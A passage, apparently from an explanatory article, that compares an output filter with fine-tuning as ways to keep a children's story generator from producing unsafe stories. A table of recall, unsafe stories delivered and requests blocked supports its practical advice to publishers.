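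| Generator | Unsafe drafts | Filter's recall | Unsafe stories delivered | Requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly safe, original | 100 | 90% | 10 | 288 |
| Mostly safe, fine-tuned | 50 | 80% | 10 | 239 |
| Often unsafe, original | 3,000 | 90% | 300 | 2,840 |
| Often unsafe, fine-tuned | 300 | 60% | 120 | 374 |

Fine-tuning the mostly safe generator halves its unsafe drafts, but readers receive as many unsafe stories as before. A plain filter is enough for this generator if ten unsafe stories in 10,000 is acceptable and the stories are already good. If that rate is too high, a better filter is probably the first thing to try, since replacing the classifier worked well for Xu and colleagues and required no change to the chatbot. A filter alone also suits developers whose policy changes often or who can access the generator only through another company's service.

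Fine-tuning the often unsafe generator is clearly worthwhile. Even with the filter's recall down to 60%, readers see fewer than half as many unsafe stories, and far fewer requests end without a story. Fine-tuning can also help a safe generator if the training examples cover what the filter misses. People would have to choose the examples of whispering voices in a dark forest, because the filter can't find them.

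Many publishers will want fine-tuning for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as matching a house style or a reading level for six-year-olds. Fine-tuning is also the only protection left if they release the generator for others to run without a filter.

Punnaivanam and Velvizhy did not test a filter alone, but a publisher can do so before paying for any training. It can put a filter on a ready-made generator, have editors read a few thousand of the stories that pass, and fine-tune only if too many of those stories are unsafe, they aren't good enough, or the filter blocks too many requests. The five-version test can then show whether the training helped.
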